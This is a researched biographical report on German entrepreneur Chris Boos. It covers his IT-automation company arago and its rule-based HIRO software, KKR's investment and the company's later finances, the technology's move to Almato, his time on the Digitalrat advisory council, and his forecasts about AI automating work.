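# Chris Boos: founder of arago and member of Germany's Digitalrat

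## Who is Chris Boos, and what did he build at arago?

Hans-Christian Boos, who goes by Chris, is a German software entrepreneur and investor. He was born in Konstanz on 2 October 1972, according to Wikipedia's *Chris Boos*. In 1995 he started the Frankfurt company arago, though accounts differ on whether he had partners. The company later sold software that keeps corporate computer systems running with little human help. From 2018 to 2021 he sat on the Digitalrat, the ten-member Digital Council that advised the German federal government on digital policy.

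### Studies and the founding of arago

Boos studied computer science at the Technical University of Darmstadt and at ETH Zurich, according to two speaker biographies: MCI's *Artificial intelligence. How to live and work in the future* (2018), for a talk at the Innsbruck business school, and the Pirate Security Conference's *Chris Boos*, for a talk in 2019. Speakers or their companies usually supply such texts. Neither biography gives his years of study. No degree appears in them or in the profiles and press releases from arago and its investor, so it is unclear whether he finished. He turned 23 in the year he started arago, when many German computer science students of that age were still enrolled.

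The *NOAH15 Berlin Speaker Book*, the programme of the 2015 NOAH technology conference, lists Boos's technical interests as graph theory (the mathematics of networks), algorithms for computers that work in parallel, and methods for routing data over several paths at once. In an October 2014 statement, Boos said he had started in "algorithmic software development" 25 years earlier, when he was about 17.

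The company shares its name with François Arago, the French physicist and politician. For much of its life it was a general IT firm. The fullest description of that business is in a press release from near the end of that period, arago (2011). The company, then trading under a longer name that translates as "Institute for complex data management", offered to build secure web portals, set up workflows for handling information, and run clients' systems in its own Frankfurt data centre. The release announced a new client, Value & Risk, which values hard-to-price financial instruments for banks and funds and was moving its critical applications to the data centre. Implisense's *arago GmbH*, a business directory entry, gives an equally broad company purpose that includes software, the sale and repair of computer systems, training and consulting.

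The 2011 release also shows that arago was already using its own automation software, AutoPilot, to run the data centre. It began selling the software widely at about the same time.

Sources disagree about who founded arago. When the investment firm KKR announced in October 2014 that it was buying a minority stake, it named two founders, Boos and Dr. Bernhard Walther, and said both managed the company, with Boos as "CEO and co-Founder". Unquote's *KKR backs IT business arago*, a trade press report on the deal, also names both men as co-founders. The NOAH Conference's 2015 book lists five founders: Boos, Martin Friedrich, Jörg Hegermann, Frank Kargl and Walther. In December 2015, arago (2015) described the company as founded by "computer scientist Chris Boos", and speaker biographies from 2018 and 2019 follow that version. No document explains the change. The earlier, more detailed accounts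 agree that Boos had at least one partner, and they deserve more weight than a one-line company description. None of them records what Walther did at arago beyond helping to manage it.

### How AutoPilot works

IT operations is the daily work of keeping a company's servers, networks and applications running. Much of it arrives as tickets, which are records opened when a monitoring tool detects a fault or an employee requests something. Arago designed AutoPilot to work through and close these tickets without a person. Going by KKR's announcement, development began around 2006.

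An administrator who knows how to deal with a fault records individual steps and the conditions under which each makes sense, but not the overall procedure. arago called such a step a knowledge item, but this report uses KKR's term, knowledge module.

*KI-Nachhilfe aus Deutschland* (Deppe, 2016), an article in a computer games magazine, gives the clearest account of the recording. It describes how arago taught its software to play Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization 2. Volunteers played online while the company logged every move. An arago employee, the player's "buddy", listened in on a call and asked why the player had made each move. With practice, players typed their reasons into a web form themselves. The reason supplies the condition for a rule. "Build a city here" is useless as a rule without "because there is a river and no enemy nearby". Each numbered module covered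 one narrow matter, such as where to found a city or when to declare war. Benedikt Schepp, arago's marketing manager, told Deppe that the company's IT work followed the same principle, with the customer's own staff supplying the modules.

Conditions are only useful if the software can check them, so AutoPilot also needs a model of the company's IT that records which machines exist, what runs on them, and which applications depend on which. In 2015 arago kept this model in a data store called GraphIT and offered an iPad app, MARS-O-Matic, in which administrators could draw their systems.

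The third part is the inference engine, a program that decides which recorded rule to apply next. It selects a module whose conditions match the current state of the problem, carries out the step, updates the state and repeats. It stops when the problem is solved or no module fits. Often several modules fit, and some contradict each other. Boos told an analyst at Everest Group, a business research firm, that the software resolves such conflicts mathematically. The firm's undated post from about 2014, *Arago in Automation Growth*, gives no formula. The analyst thought the engine sounded like a neural network, but noted that Boos had not used the term.

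In this illustration, which uses invented modules, a monitoring tool opens a ticket because a server's disk is full. The model records that the server runs Linux and hosts a web shop. One module, which applies to any Linux machine with a full disk, lists the largest folders. Old log files, in which programs record their activity, turn out to fill more than half the disk. A second module applies when old logs take up most of the space and the company has no duty to keep them, and it compresses them. A third checks whether the logs are growing unusually fast, since a program stuck in an error can write the same line millions of times. The logs are growing at a normal rate, so a fourth module confirms that there is enough free space and closes the ticket.

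Now the same ticket comes from a database server. The engine again lists the largest folders, but this time the database's record of recent transactions is filling the disk. Compressing that record could do damage, so the condition of the second module fails. A fifth module, which the database team wrote for another purpose, does fit. It makes a backup, then clears the records that the backup covers. The closing module works as before, so the engine can handle the ticket even though nobody wrote a procedure for full disks on database servers.

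### Scripts, learned models and recorded rules

A fixed script would have run the same commands in the same order on both machines. *You must integrate Automation to achieve Genuine Scale*, a paper on arago's software from about 2019 by the analyst firm HFS Research, calls such scripts brittle because a small change in the process can break them.

Modules also reduce the number of pieces that have to be written. Suppose a fault can occur on four operating systems, from five causes, with three possible remedies. Covering every combination would take 60 scripts, but only 12 modules if each system, cause and remedy has its own. Real systems are less tidy because the pieces interact and some combinations need their own rule, but this reduction is what arago was selling. Its case study of the Swiss telecom company Swisscom, *Swisscom achieves 90% service support automation with arago GmbH's HIRO*,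 claims that an existing installation grew to more than 50 uses and over 150 further tasks with only eight additional modules.

AutoPilot's closest relatives in the history of AI are expert systems, programs that reason from rules supplied by specialists. *AOI* (2025), a paper on automating cloud operations, describes early efforts in the field as relying mainly on such systems. The main alternative is software that finds patterns in large amounts of data. HFS Research granted that machine learning handles varied inputs better than scripts do, but objected that each variation needs a new model. That objection is weaker now, because *A Survey of AIOps in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) covers methods that look up similar past incidents and pass them to a language model, which then proposes the cause without anyone writing a rule for the new case. Recorded rules still let an administrator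 trace every step to a module and correct it. However, people have to write those modules, and HFS Research, though favourable to arago, conceded that arago's software may take more effort to set up than traditional automation.

arago did not present its product as a pure rule system. It later renamed the platform HIRO, short for "Human Intelligence Robotically Optimized", and arago (2016) described it as machine reasoning "enhanced with machine learning". Which part of the work fell to which method, the company left vague. In Deppe's account the improvement comes largely from more people contributing more modules, and the early games show what happens when the collection has gaps. Faced with enemy armoured infantry, HIRO built a submarine in a small inland lake. By early November 2016, about three months after the recording began, it was winning almost every match at the highest level, Deppe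 reported. That is quick progress for a method that depends on interviews, though a game has fixed rules and a company's IT does not.

### The Open Graph of IT

Companies can share modules only if they describe their systems in the same terms. If one bank's model has a "server" and another's has a "host", a rule about servers won't work at the second bank. To solve this, arago published an ontology called the Open Graph of IT (OGIT), a shared vocabulary that defines kinds of things and the relations between them so that software can reason about them.

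OGIT's *Basic Concepts*, a 2016 guide, describes three building blocks. An entity is a thing or concept, a verb is a relation between two entities, and an attribute ties an entity to a plain value such as a number or text. In the disk example, the server and the web shop would be entities, "runs on" would be the verb linking them, and the amount of free space would be an attribute of the server.

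The guide arranges all this in five layers. The innermost layer holds general concepts such as "device", which only an Ontology Board may change. The next layer covers particular fields, such as cost and service management, and specialists in those fields maintain it. The other three layers hold the attributes that every entry of a given type must have, those recommended from experience, and those that users add freely for their own purposes. If several users add much the same attribute, it can move into the recommended set.

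This loose outer edge was deliberate, in keeping with the project's motto, "evolution over standardization". The guide criticises an earlier scheme, IBM's Common Data Model, for requiring too much detail and allowing no ambiguity or error. Corporate inventories are full of duplicates and outdated entries, and a vocabulary that rejected them all would leave little data to use.

*Welcome to the Open Graph of IT Ontology*, the front page of OGIT's code repository, sets the goal of becoming for IT what Google's Knowledge Graph and Facebook's Social Graph are in their areas. Judging by that page, the project fell far short, since only 38 users of the code-hosting site GitHub had bookmarked it. Bookmarks are a crude measure, though, and corporate users may leave no trace there. The vocabulary has outlasted arago's independence. The page's contact address now belongs to Almato, the company that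 later took over the technology, and arago's older copy carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse it.

### What share of the work did it automate?

Published automation figures for arago's software range from 80 to 90 percent, but they measure different things. The NOAH Conference's book gives a goal of 80 percent of all IT service management tasks. KKR, which had just invested, wrote in 2014 of "automation rates of up to almost 90 percent" and did not specify of what. Unquote attributed a similar figure for IT processes to arago itself. In December 2015 arago promised that the software would learn to solve up to 90 percent of all tasks and cut the cost of running IT by 30 to 50 percent. Most of these figures are qualified by "up to", so a customer with a far lower rate would not contradict them.

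The most specific numbers are in Everest Group's post, and they also came from arago. By the company's count, AutoPilot processed nearly 2 million client tickets in 2013 and handled about 87 percent of them from start to finish without human help. The rate was highest, at 98 percent, in middleware, the software between the operating system and the business applications.

Even if the count is right, 87 percent of tickets is likely a smaller share of the work, because monitoring tools produce many small, repetitive alerts, which are the easiest to automate. arago itself estimates that costs fall by only 30 to 50 percent when nearly nine in ten tickets are resolved automatically. This suggests that the remaining tickets were the expensive ones, or that much of the budget goes on other things.

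No published account includes an independent measurement of these rates. arago said in 2011 that the testing organisation TÜV Rheinland had tested and certified AutoPilot, but did not say what the test covered. The closest thing to a customer's figure comes from Swisscom. HFS Research credits Swisscom's head of automation, Roger Jaussi, with using arago's software to save nearly 57,000 hours of work over an unstated period. arago's case study gives a higher figure, more than 100,000 hours a year, though the two may cover different dates or departments.

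Everest Group reported that arago's customers could choose to pay by the number of tickets automated. This counts in arago's favour, because customers who did so had good reason to check the number. Everest Group didn't mention in its post how many chose this option.

Everest Group's analyst was impressed on the whole. Arago's revenue had more than tripled since 2011, and its clients included two major global IT service providers. The analyst expected the software to do best in large, mixed IT environments, where fixed scripts work poorly. Another attraction was that the engine could in principle handle business processes as well as IT. HFS Research's *Autonomics Advances the Conversation Beyond RPA* singled this out in 2015 as arago's main advantage over its direct rivals.

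The analyst also warned in the post that technology this advanced could add complexity and generate tickets of its own, at least while the stock of knowledge was small. arago planned a community in which clients would share or sell modules, which would have eased that problem, but most clients wanted the software on their own premises. The analyst worried more about arago's size, as it had 92 employees, all in Germany, and more demand than they could serve. The analyst expected the shortage to hurt most in initial consulting and training. The product relied on recorded expertise, so somebody had to teach each new customer's experts to write down what they knew.

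## What happened to arago after KKR invested?

In late 2013 arago decided to sell AutoPilot worldwide. Boos would have to build a business in the United States while still running the one in Germany, and he and his colleagues did not feel comfortable doing that alone. Bailey's *Deal in focus*, an article for Unquote, gives this as Boos's reason for seeking an investor. On 16 October 2014 KKR, a large American investment firm best known for buying whole companies with borrowed money, announced that it was buying a minority stake in arago. A Frankfurt software maker with about 70 employees was an unusual choice for KKR.

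### KKR's investment

KKR did not disclose the terms, but Bailey reported that it was investing about $55 million and taking two seats on arago's board. KKR usually invests through funds of other people's money, but this deal was too small for them, so the firm paid mainly from its own balance sheet. Philipp Freise, who led KKR's media and digital investments in Europe, told Bailey that KKR might set up a separate fund for such deals once it had a team and a track record.

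Boos said a company with disruptive technology could easily find money, but that it was "hard to get an offer from somebody for more than just money". Besides money, KKR offered help with managing fast growth and access to the more than 90 companies it had invested in. Those companies together spent nearly $10 billion a year on IT, so each was a possible customer. Boos admitted that he and his team were good technologists who lacked KKR's experience growing companies. He also wanted an investor who understood selling to businesses. It is unclear how many of KKR's companies ever bought arago's software.

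Not all of the reported $55 million, worth about €43 million at the time, reached arago. According to arago's *Annual financial statements as of December 31, 2015 and management report*, its capital reserve was only €27.0 million at the end of 2014. This reserve holds what investors pay for new shares above their face value, and it did not grow in 2015 or 2016. KKR had described its investment as "primary capital", meaning money that goes to the company and not to its existing owners. Some of the money may have gone to existing owners anyway, or the reported figure may have been too high.

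arago changed its legal form at about the same time. KKR's announcement refers to arago AG, a stock corporation, but the 2015 accounts are those of arago GmbH, a private limited company. They list Bernhard Walther, Boos's co-founder, as a managing director of the GmbH from 21 November 2014, so the change probably took effect about five weeks after the deal. The NOAH Conference still used the old name in 2015. The reason for the change is unclear. One practical difference is that shareholders can give the managers of a GmbH binding instructions, while the management board of an AG runs the company on its own responsibility. Investors who want a say in the business often prefer a GmbH for that reason.

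Walther left the management in January 2015 and chaired arago's new advisory board until the end of 2016. Lucian Schönefelder of KKR then became chair, with Freise as his deputy. Another member left in March 2017. arago's *Annual financial statements as of December 31, 2016 and management report* lists only one remaining member besides Schönefelder and Freise, which would give KKR two of the three seats, although it held a minority of the shares. It is unclear how much power the board had over Boos.

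### Sales, losses and the American business

arago began 2015 with €27 million in cash and a good reputation. The research firm Gartner had just named it a "Cool Vendor" in IT operations. The company spent the year preparing for the worldwide launch. It enlarged its sales and implementation team from 5 people to 17, hired a chief marketing officer and a head of sales for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and set up an American subsidiary with offices in New York.

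arago sold no licences for its automation software in 2015, and its older business, which billed by the hour, shrank sharply. Total sales fell by 71 percent, and a small profit turned into a loss of nearly €8 million. The managers called the year disappointing in their report.

| Year | Sales | Profit or loss | Cash at year end | Average staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | €11.0m | +€0.5m | €27.0m | 70 |
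| 2015 | €3.2m | −€7.9m | €14.9m | 78 |
| 2016 | €7.4m | −€9.9m | €13.9m | 101 |
| 2017 (preliminary) | €10.3m | −€5.2m | €8.3m | not given |

These figures cover only the German company, because arago was small enough to be exempt from publishing accounts for the whole group. That may explain why the average of 70 staff for 2014 is below the 92 employees that Everest Group reported around then. A consulting subsidiary had its own employees, whom arago planned to take over in 2016, so part of that year's rise in staff may be people who moved from the subsidiary.

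In February 2016 arago renamed AutoPilot HIRO, and licences began to sell. Banks and service providers in Europe, India and the United States signed contracts worth more than €1 million each. Reported sales more than doubled, but €2.5 million of the total came from services that arago billed to its own American subsidiary, which counted as sales for the first time because German accounting rules had changed. Without that income, sales were about €4.9 million, 53 percent more than the year before. The sales figure slightly understates arago's position, because a customer had paid in advance for services that arago could only count as income later. That payment made up most of the €3.5 million in deferred income at the end of the year.

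Arago sought an investor mainly because of its American business, which was also where it lost the most. By the end of 2016 the American subsidiary owed arago €5.1 million, and arago wrote off the entire sum, which made up just over half of the year's loss. The write-off means that the managers no longer counted on getting the money back, though the subsidiary may still have had promising customers. In the same report, the managers named successes in the American market among their reasons for optimism.

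Management turnover was also high. One chief financial officer stayed for five months in 2015. The chief operating officer appointed in October 2016 resigned in March 2018, and later that month the shareholders dismissed the head of the American business, who had held the post for about six months. Boos remained chief executive throughout.

According to preliminary figures, arago's results improved in 2017, with sales of €10.3 million and a loss about half that of 2016. Sales were still slightly lower than in 2014, when KKR invested, and an unknown part of them may again have come from arago's own subsidiary. But arago now earned a larger share of its revenue from licences, which cost little to sell again and don't take up staff hours the way consulting does.

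In May 2017 the shareholders agreed to issue new shares, equal to 5.8 percent of the enlarged capital, for €2 million. That price values the whole company at about €34 million. If KKR paid $55 million for less than half of arago in 2014, the company was then worth more than $110 million. The comparison is rough, because the buyer of the new shares, who is not named in the accounts, may have had a right to a special price. But a fall in value would fit arago's results in the years between.

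arago was also running short of cash. Assuming the €2 million arrived in 2017, the company used up about €7.6 million that year and had €8.3 million left at the end of it. At that rate the money would have lasted until early 2019. The managers expected sales to rise slightly in 2018 and the company to make another loss. arago must therefore have cut its costs, found new money or sold much more than it expected, because it was still in business in about 2019, when HFS Research wrote about its work for Swisscom. Which of these happened is unclear.

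### The move to Almato

By 2025 Boos was working for Almato, a subsidiary of the German IT services group DATAGROUP. In September 2025, Almato's staff page, *Management*, listed him as "Managing Director, Almato AI". Almato had about 160 employees, and other people were its chief executive and chief technology officer. "Almato AI" may be a separate company or a department. It is unclear whether Boos still held the post in late 2026.

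Almato was founded in 2002 and, unlike arago, specialised in robotic process automation, in which software follows a script to operate other programs much as an office worker would. DATAGROUP (2018) bought the company when it had 40 employees and annual revenue of about €4 million. Two years later DATAGROUP (2020) merged it with a sister company that developed apps to form Almato AG. DATAGROUP's *2020 2021 Annual Financial Statement* (2022) still described Almato's services as software robots, digital assistants and apps.

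By March 2025 Almato had a different product, a data platform called Bardioc, which resembles arago's technology in several ways. OGIT's contact address is now Almato's. Boos and the technology therefore probably arrived at Almato between 2021 and early 2025, but it is unclear exactly when, or whether they came together.

It is equally unclear how the technology changed hands. DATAGROUP's *Mergers & Acquisitions* page lists 36 purchases since 2006. Some of the firms had only ten employees, and Almato itself bought one of them, Aristech. arago is not on the list, so DATAGROUP probably did not buy the whole company. It or Almato could still have bought the software alone or licensed it. Or Boos could have joined Almato and built a new product there, since anyone may reuse the OGIT vocabulary. But the change of contact address suggests a more formal arrangement, because a free licence to use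 a project does not give control of it.

It is also unclear what became of arago GmbH or of KKR's stake in it. The company directory Implisense still listed arago in June 2025, with Boos as the contact, but its entries are compiled automatically and the profile does not show whether arago was still trading. A second company may also have been involved. In March 2018, arago's shareholders revived a subsidiary that was being wound up and renamed it arago da vinci GmbH, for reasons not given in the accounts.

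KKR became an owner of DATAGROUP in 2025, when it and HHS bought out the company's stock market investors. *DATAGROUP has been taken private by HHS and KKR*, a notice from Lincoln International, which advised on the deal, describes HHS as a firm managed by DATAGROUP's founder, Max Schaber. DATAGROUP was far larger than arago, with 37 locations and four data centres in Germany. There is no evidence that the purchase was connected to KKR's investment in arago eleven years earlier.

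### Bardioc and arago's earlier design

Almato's *The Semantic Intelligence Revolution*, a company brochure, presents Bardioc as a semantic data platform based on an open ontology. "Semantic" means that the platform stores what data refers to as well as the data itself. For example, if a manufacturer's sales and repair systems use different numbers for the same customer, a semantic platform can record that both numbers refer to one company and link that company to its contracts, machines and open complaints. A program can then find every customer whose contract is about to expire and whose machine has just broken down, even though no single system holds both facts.

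arago's counterpart was GraphIT, which the NOAH Conference profile describes as a store for any data on technology and the things around it, open to other applications, with detailed rules on who may see what. Almato likewise advertises control over access to the data in Bardioc, as well as an ontology that customers can extend as they connect more systems. That was also the idea behind OGIT's loose outer layers. Bardioc's open ontology may well be OGIT itself, given who now looks after the project.

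The two products also reach decisions in a similar way. Where arago had a traceable inference engine, Almato advertises a reasoning engine that "infers and acts autonomously", together with a full record of every change. It is unclear whether Almato's engine descends from arago's or still depends on knowledge modules. Even a direct descendant might share little code with AutoPilot, because arago had already begun work on a replacement engine in 2016.

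The main change is what customers buy. arago sold automation, supported by GraphIT. Almato mainly sells the data platform, and automation is one of its uses. Almato also places more emphasis on European control of data, which matters to public authorities and the armed forces. DATAGROUP's *Bardioc in Defense Cloud* announced that the platform would become part of a cloud service certified for material at the lowest German government secrecy level.

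IT support is still one of the uses, and the sales pitch has barely changed. In 2014 Boos told Bailey that companies wanted to automate without first standardising their processes. Almato's case study on faster ticket handling, *85 % schnellere Ticket-Bearbeitung mit Service-Desk-Automatisierung*, makes the same promise for Bardioc. It claims that after six months the platform was automatically processing 41 percent of the tickets at DATAGROUP's own service desk.

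That is less than half of the 87 percent that arago reported for its clients in 2013, but the two figures measure different work. A service desk deals largely with requests that people write in their own words, which are harder to automate than monitoring alerts. Six months is also a short time for a system to build up knowledge. However, software can process a ticket without solving it, and DATAGROUP is reporting on its own product, since it owns Almato.

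Requests in everyday language had been difficult for arago too. In 2015 it started a research project with Cogia Intelligence to let HIRO act on a ticket's text as well as its technical data. Almato has since bought technology for this kind of work. In 2026 it announced the purchase of Aristech, a 35-person Heidelberg company that makes AI agents for customer service, and said it would add Aristech's software for phone calls, email and chat to Bardioc.

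## What did Boos do on the Digitalrat and in other advisory roles?

Boos joined the Digitalrat in August 2018. In their coalition agreement that March, Chancellor Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats, their Bavarian sister party and the Social Democrats promised a council for "close exchange between politics and national as well as international experts", in the speakers' agency Expert Marketplace's translation of the official announcement, *Digital Council*. Merkel wanted a small group that would push the government and ask it "uncomfortable questions". The government created the council by decree on 7 August. On 22 August the cabinet appointed ten members, who met for the first time that day.

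### Members and topics

Katrin Suder, a physicist and former management consultant, chaired the council. Until that spring she had been a state secretary, the rank just below minister, in the defence ministry. Five members worked at universities or research institutes: Urs Gasser at Harvard, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger at Oxford, Beth Noveck at New York University, Ada Pellert at the distance-learning university in Hagen and Peter Parycek at Fraunhofer FOKUS. Andreas Weigend, a consultant and author, had been Amazon's chief scientist.

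The other three ran companies they had founded or co-founded. Ijad Madisch headed ResearchGate, a social network for scientists, Stephanie Kaiser headed the digital health company Heartbeat Labs, and Boos headed arago. The government said it had picked both start-up founders and established entrepreneurs. arago was 23 years old, so Boos probably counted as established. He was also the only one of the three known mainly for AI. *Digital Council to take Germany forward digitally* (Schahinian, 2018), an article for the Hannover Messe trade fair, introduced arago as a specialist AI company. The government was planning an AI strategy at the time, which would have been a good reason to want Boos, but it published only general criteria, not its reasons for choosing each member.

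Fraunhofer FOKUS's *E-governance expert Peter Parycek appointed to the Digital Council* (2018) lists the council's main topics as the future of work, the handling of data, start-ups, and new ways for people to participate. The members were also to consider how digital technology affects culture and society. Merkel had named different priorities a few days earlier. She wanted progress on broadband and mobile networks, digital teaching material for schools, online access to public services, and the AI strategy, according to Expert Marketplace's *Former State Secretary Suder becomes chairwoman of the Digital Council*.

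The AfD, a right-wing opposition party, asked the government which list would take priority. The government did not specify one in its reply (Bundesregierung, 2018). It said the council would advise on its own initiative or at the government's request, and would decide how to work.

### Access without powers

The council had no powers and no budget of its own. The government told the AfD that the council needed neither, because its value lay in its members' varied experience. Members worked unpaid, though in September 2018 the government was still deciding how much to give them for expenses.

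The Chancellery set aside €90,000 for the Digitalrat's work in 2019, according to the government's reply to questions from the liberal FDP (Bundesregierung, 2019). It set aside €440,000 for the council that checks the cost of new laws and nearly €8 million for the council on sustainable development, which also runs funding programmes.

Members did get access to decision-makers. They were to meet Merkel and other members of the government at least twice a year, and could hold further meetings among themselves. That was a good deal of attention for such a small, inexpensive group. But the decree made meetings confidential, and the council could publish its conclusions only with the Chancellery's agreement, so the public had little chance to compare the advice with what the government did.

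That made the council hard to judge by the government's own test. In reply to a question from the FDP, the government said it would measure the council's success by the effect of its statements on policy. To apply that test, an outsider would need to know what the council had recommended and whether the government had already been planning to do it.

On the day of the appointments, the industry association Bitkom (2018) welcomed the council but said that Germany's main problem was implementation. Broadband, the schools programme, the portal for public services and the AI strategy all needed quick action, and a council without powers could not deliver any of them.

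### How the council worked

In May 2021 Kaiser and Madisch described the council's work on the government's podcast, *Aus Regierungskreisen* (Bundesregierung, 2021). They were judging their own work, and the podcast belongs to the government they advised, so their praise for the results deserves some caution, but their description of the council's routine is more useful.

The council chose five focus topics because its members feared that they would otherwise achieve nothing in such a wide field. Usually two members, and sometimes one, prepared a topic and took it to the full group, which often threw out the first and second ideas. Once everyone agreed, the council presented its proposals to the chancellor and several ministers. Kaiser said that all members stood behind every recommendation. After each meeting, the members discussed whether they were advising the government in the right way.

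Kaiser spoke of nine members, although the government had counted ten in January 2019. She did not explain the difference, so it is unclear whether someone had left.

Both founders had to get used to the government's pace. Madisch said he had arrived sceptical and found that the government listened well, but he still thought it could and should move faster. He credited Gasser with teaching him that some slowness is useful because a government has to bring more than 80 million people along with it. Kaiser said the members had to adapt to how officials worked, because an outsider who simply announced a new method would get nowhere.

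### What came of the advice

Kaiser and Madisch discussed three results. The smallest was a series of workshops for state secretaries. The council proposed the workshops at its first meeting, and Kaiser said making them happen took a long time and was quite difficult.

A more technical project concerned the registers in which public offices keep data about residents. A youth welfare office cannot see what the local citizens' office has on file, so people have to supply the same information again. Names and dates of birth can't reliably link the files, because different people can share them. The solution was a common number that every office can use to match its records. Such changes are meant to end inconveniences like one Kaiser described, when she filled in a childcare voucher application online but then had to print it and send it by post.

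The third result was DigitalService4Germany, a software company owned by the federal government. Kaiser said that the council had recommended founding it. Previously, a ministry that needed software wrote a long specification, invited bids and gave the job to an outside firm. Officials had to describe the finished product before anyone had tried it, and the knowledge gained in building it stayed with the contractor. The new company's developers would instead work in short steps, building a simple version, testing it with citizens or officials, and improving it. Kaiser named the United Kingdom as a country that already developed software inside government.

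DigitalService is the clearest sign that the council had some effect, and was also a practical response to Bitkom's complaint about implementation. According to the company's management report, *Lagebericht 2021*, the federal government owned all its shares at the end of that year. Its supervisory board, which included Kaiser, first met in February 2021. The company outlasted the council, and DigitalService (2022) called itself the government's central digitalization unit.

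Digital policy as a whole had mixed results. Bitkom (2021) counted 135 digital projects in the coalition agreement and found that the government had completed 64 and partly completed 47, while the other 24 had come to nothing. Bitkom's president called this a decent result but no breakthrough. The figures are weak evidence of the quality of the council's advice, since the coalition had chosen these projects before the council existed and the ministries were responsible for carrying them out.

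### Boos's own part

None of the three results can be traced to Boos. Kaiser said that she and Madisch kept supporting the software company after the council recommended it, and that Parycek pushed the work on registers. Neither she nor Madisch mentioned Boos in the podcast.

Boos may well have prepared one of the five topics himself, since one or two members prepared each. Kaiser gave entrepreneurship as an example of a topic, which would have suited Boos, but it would have suited her and Madisch equally well. Because the meetings were confidential and the recommendations were joint, his own contribution cannot be separated from the council's.

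### Objections to the council

Opposition parties questioned the council's make-up from the start. The AfD asked why the government had appointed people from research and business but nobody from civil society. It gave the examples of the Chaos Computer Club, Germany's best-known hacker association, and Digitale Gesellschaft, which campaigns on digital rights.

The government replied that it had chosen individuals, not associations or their representatives, so it could not have left out civil society. It also expected members to bring in other views through their international networks. This only partly answers the question, because the government could have appointed someone from a civil society group as an individual, just as it appointed Boos and not an association of software companies. These networks are also a weak substitute for a seat, because members decide whom to consult.

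The AfD objected that Merkel had promised outside advice and then chosen a chair, Suder, who had only just left a ministry. The government answered that workable proposals required somebody who knew how government operates. That is a reasonable defence, particularly as Kaiser and Madisch later said how much they had to learn about this, but it is a better argument for putting Suder on the council than for making her chair.

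The AfD also asked how the government would prevent conflicts of interest among members who, like Boos, were investors, consultants or company founders, and what rules of conduct applied to them. The government named no rules, but said that members received no exclusive information or other advantages that could create such a conflict.

This is hard to reconcile with confidential meetings with the chancellor, where members could hear about plans early. An adviser can also favour his own industry without inside information. Boos ran a company that sold AI software while advising a government that was about to decide how to promote AI. There is no evidence that he used the position for arago's benefit, but nothing in the government's answer would have prevented him from doing so.

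### Too many digital bodies

Critics from several sides doubted that Germany needed another council. In November 2018, *Digitalgremien der Bundesregierung*, by Green party members Rößner, Christmann and colleagues (2018), listed the posts and groups that had appeared since the election. Besides the Digitalrat, there were a minister of state for digitization, a cabinet committee, commissions on data ethics and competition law, and an "Innovation Council". Parliament had also set up two inquiries, on AI and vocational training. The Greens wrote that it was hardly clear how these bodies differed or overlapped, and asked who would turn their recommendations into one policy.

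The law professor Eric Hilgendorf, who sat on two government advisory bodies himself, raised the same doubt in a business law journal. His article *Der Digitalrat* (Hilgendorf, 2018) named several more institutions that dealt with similar questions. He still welcomed the council, because he thought the social effects of digital technology were too large and complex for any one discipline. But he worried that politicians often use expert groups as cover for decisions they have already made.

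Hilgendorf also thought the council would need good public relations to win acceptance for its advice. But its meetings were confidential, and the Chancellery had no publicity budget for it in 2019.

When the AfD asked about overlap, the government had already replied that the bodies had different jobs. The Digitalrat was to supply ideas and momentum from outside, while the data ethics commission was to write ethical guidelines and propose specific rules. The distinction is clear enough for those two, but the government did not explain how it would settle contradictory advice, which the AfD had also asked about. It also did not plan to close any existing body to make room for the new one.

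The AfD suggested that a single digital ministry would do better. The government rejected this because digital policy affects every ministry's work and cannot sensibly be separated from it.

### The end of the council

The members' appointments were tied to the parliamentary term, so the council's work ended in autumn 2021. When asked in May 2021 whether Germany should have a new council, Madisch said that the existing one had started most of what it came to do, and that the government should now consider which structure would best continue the work.

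In December 2021 the next chancellor, Olaf Scholz, turned the transport ministry into a Ministry for Digital and Transport and redistributed digital responsibilities among the ministries. There was still no single ministry for everything digital. Responsibility for computer games, for example, moved to the economics ministry (Bundesregierung, 2022).

In 2022 the new ministry, abbreviated BMDV, appointed a 19-person advisory board for the government's digital strategy. Unlike the Digitalrat, the board included representatives of civil society. It also had a narrower task: to help ministries carry out an existing strategy and show the public their progress. Both changes addressed criticisms the Digitalrat had faced in 2018, though a board tied to one strategy is less free to choose its own questions.

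### Other advisory and board roles

When Boos joined the council, he was also a "board member and investor of various companies and start-ups", according to the member list that Fraunhofer FOKUS published in August 2018. The list does not name the companies, and it is unclear which boards he sat on, for how long, or whether he supervised the companies or only advised them. The Digitalrat is the only advisory post for which official documents confirm his appointment.

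## What has Boos said about AI, work and fear of machines?

In March 2018, five months before he joined the Digitalrat, Boos told the consulting firm Roland Berger that AI could run 80 percent of today's industry, including services. In Roland Berger's *Reinventing your company for the digital age with AI* (2018), he reasoned that processes govern about 80 percent of what people do in business, so AI can do that work. He had a commercial interest in the claim, since arago sold software for this kind of automation.

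### The 80 percent argument

Boos gave no source for the figure. It matches arago's 2015 goal for IT service tasks, so he may have extended a number from IT operations to business as a whole.

Even if the figure is right, the conclusion doesn't follow. A process can fix the steps and their order and still leave a person to judge how to carry them out. An insurer's process for water damage claims, for example, might require staff to register the claim, check the policy, estimate the damage, decide whether the customer was careless, and pay. Software can easily check the policy, but deciding whether the customer was careless may take a phone call and a judgment about whether the customer's account is plausible.

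Long processes are harder still. If software gets each of ten steps right 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes all ten correctly in only about 60 percent of cases, and somebody has to find and fix the errors in the rest.

Boos made a better argument to Phil Fersht, the head of HFS Research, in an undated interview that seems to be from 2017 or 2018. He said AI could automate one-off tasks that nobody has posed in that form before. This was the idea behind arago's knowledge modules. An unusual insurance claim would then just need different steps. But somebody must have recorded those steps, and the software must be able to check when they apply, which is hard if that depends on something no database records, such as whether the customer was careless.

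In the same interview Boos said that machines would "most likely do 80% of what we are doing today". He limited this to processes that people have already mastered and that are not "entirely based on language". The second condition matters a lot in offices, where much of the work is reading, writing and talking. The slides for his September 2019 talk in Bad Homburg, Boos (2019), *Artificial Intelligence*, state that AI can and will run anything that is a process, and include neither condition. Slides are brief, so the omission may not mean he had changed his mind.

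Fersht had asked about the next 10 to 15 years, so the deadline for the forecast is 2027 at the earliest. The Bad Homburg slides also quote a more modest forecast from the World Economic Forum that machines would do 52 percent of all tasks in 2025, up from 29 percent in 2018.

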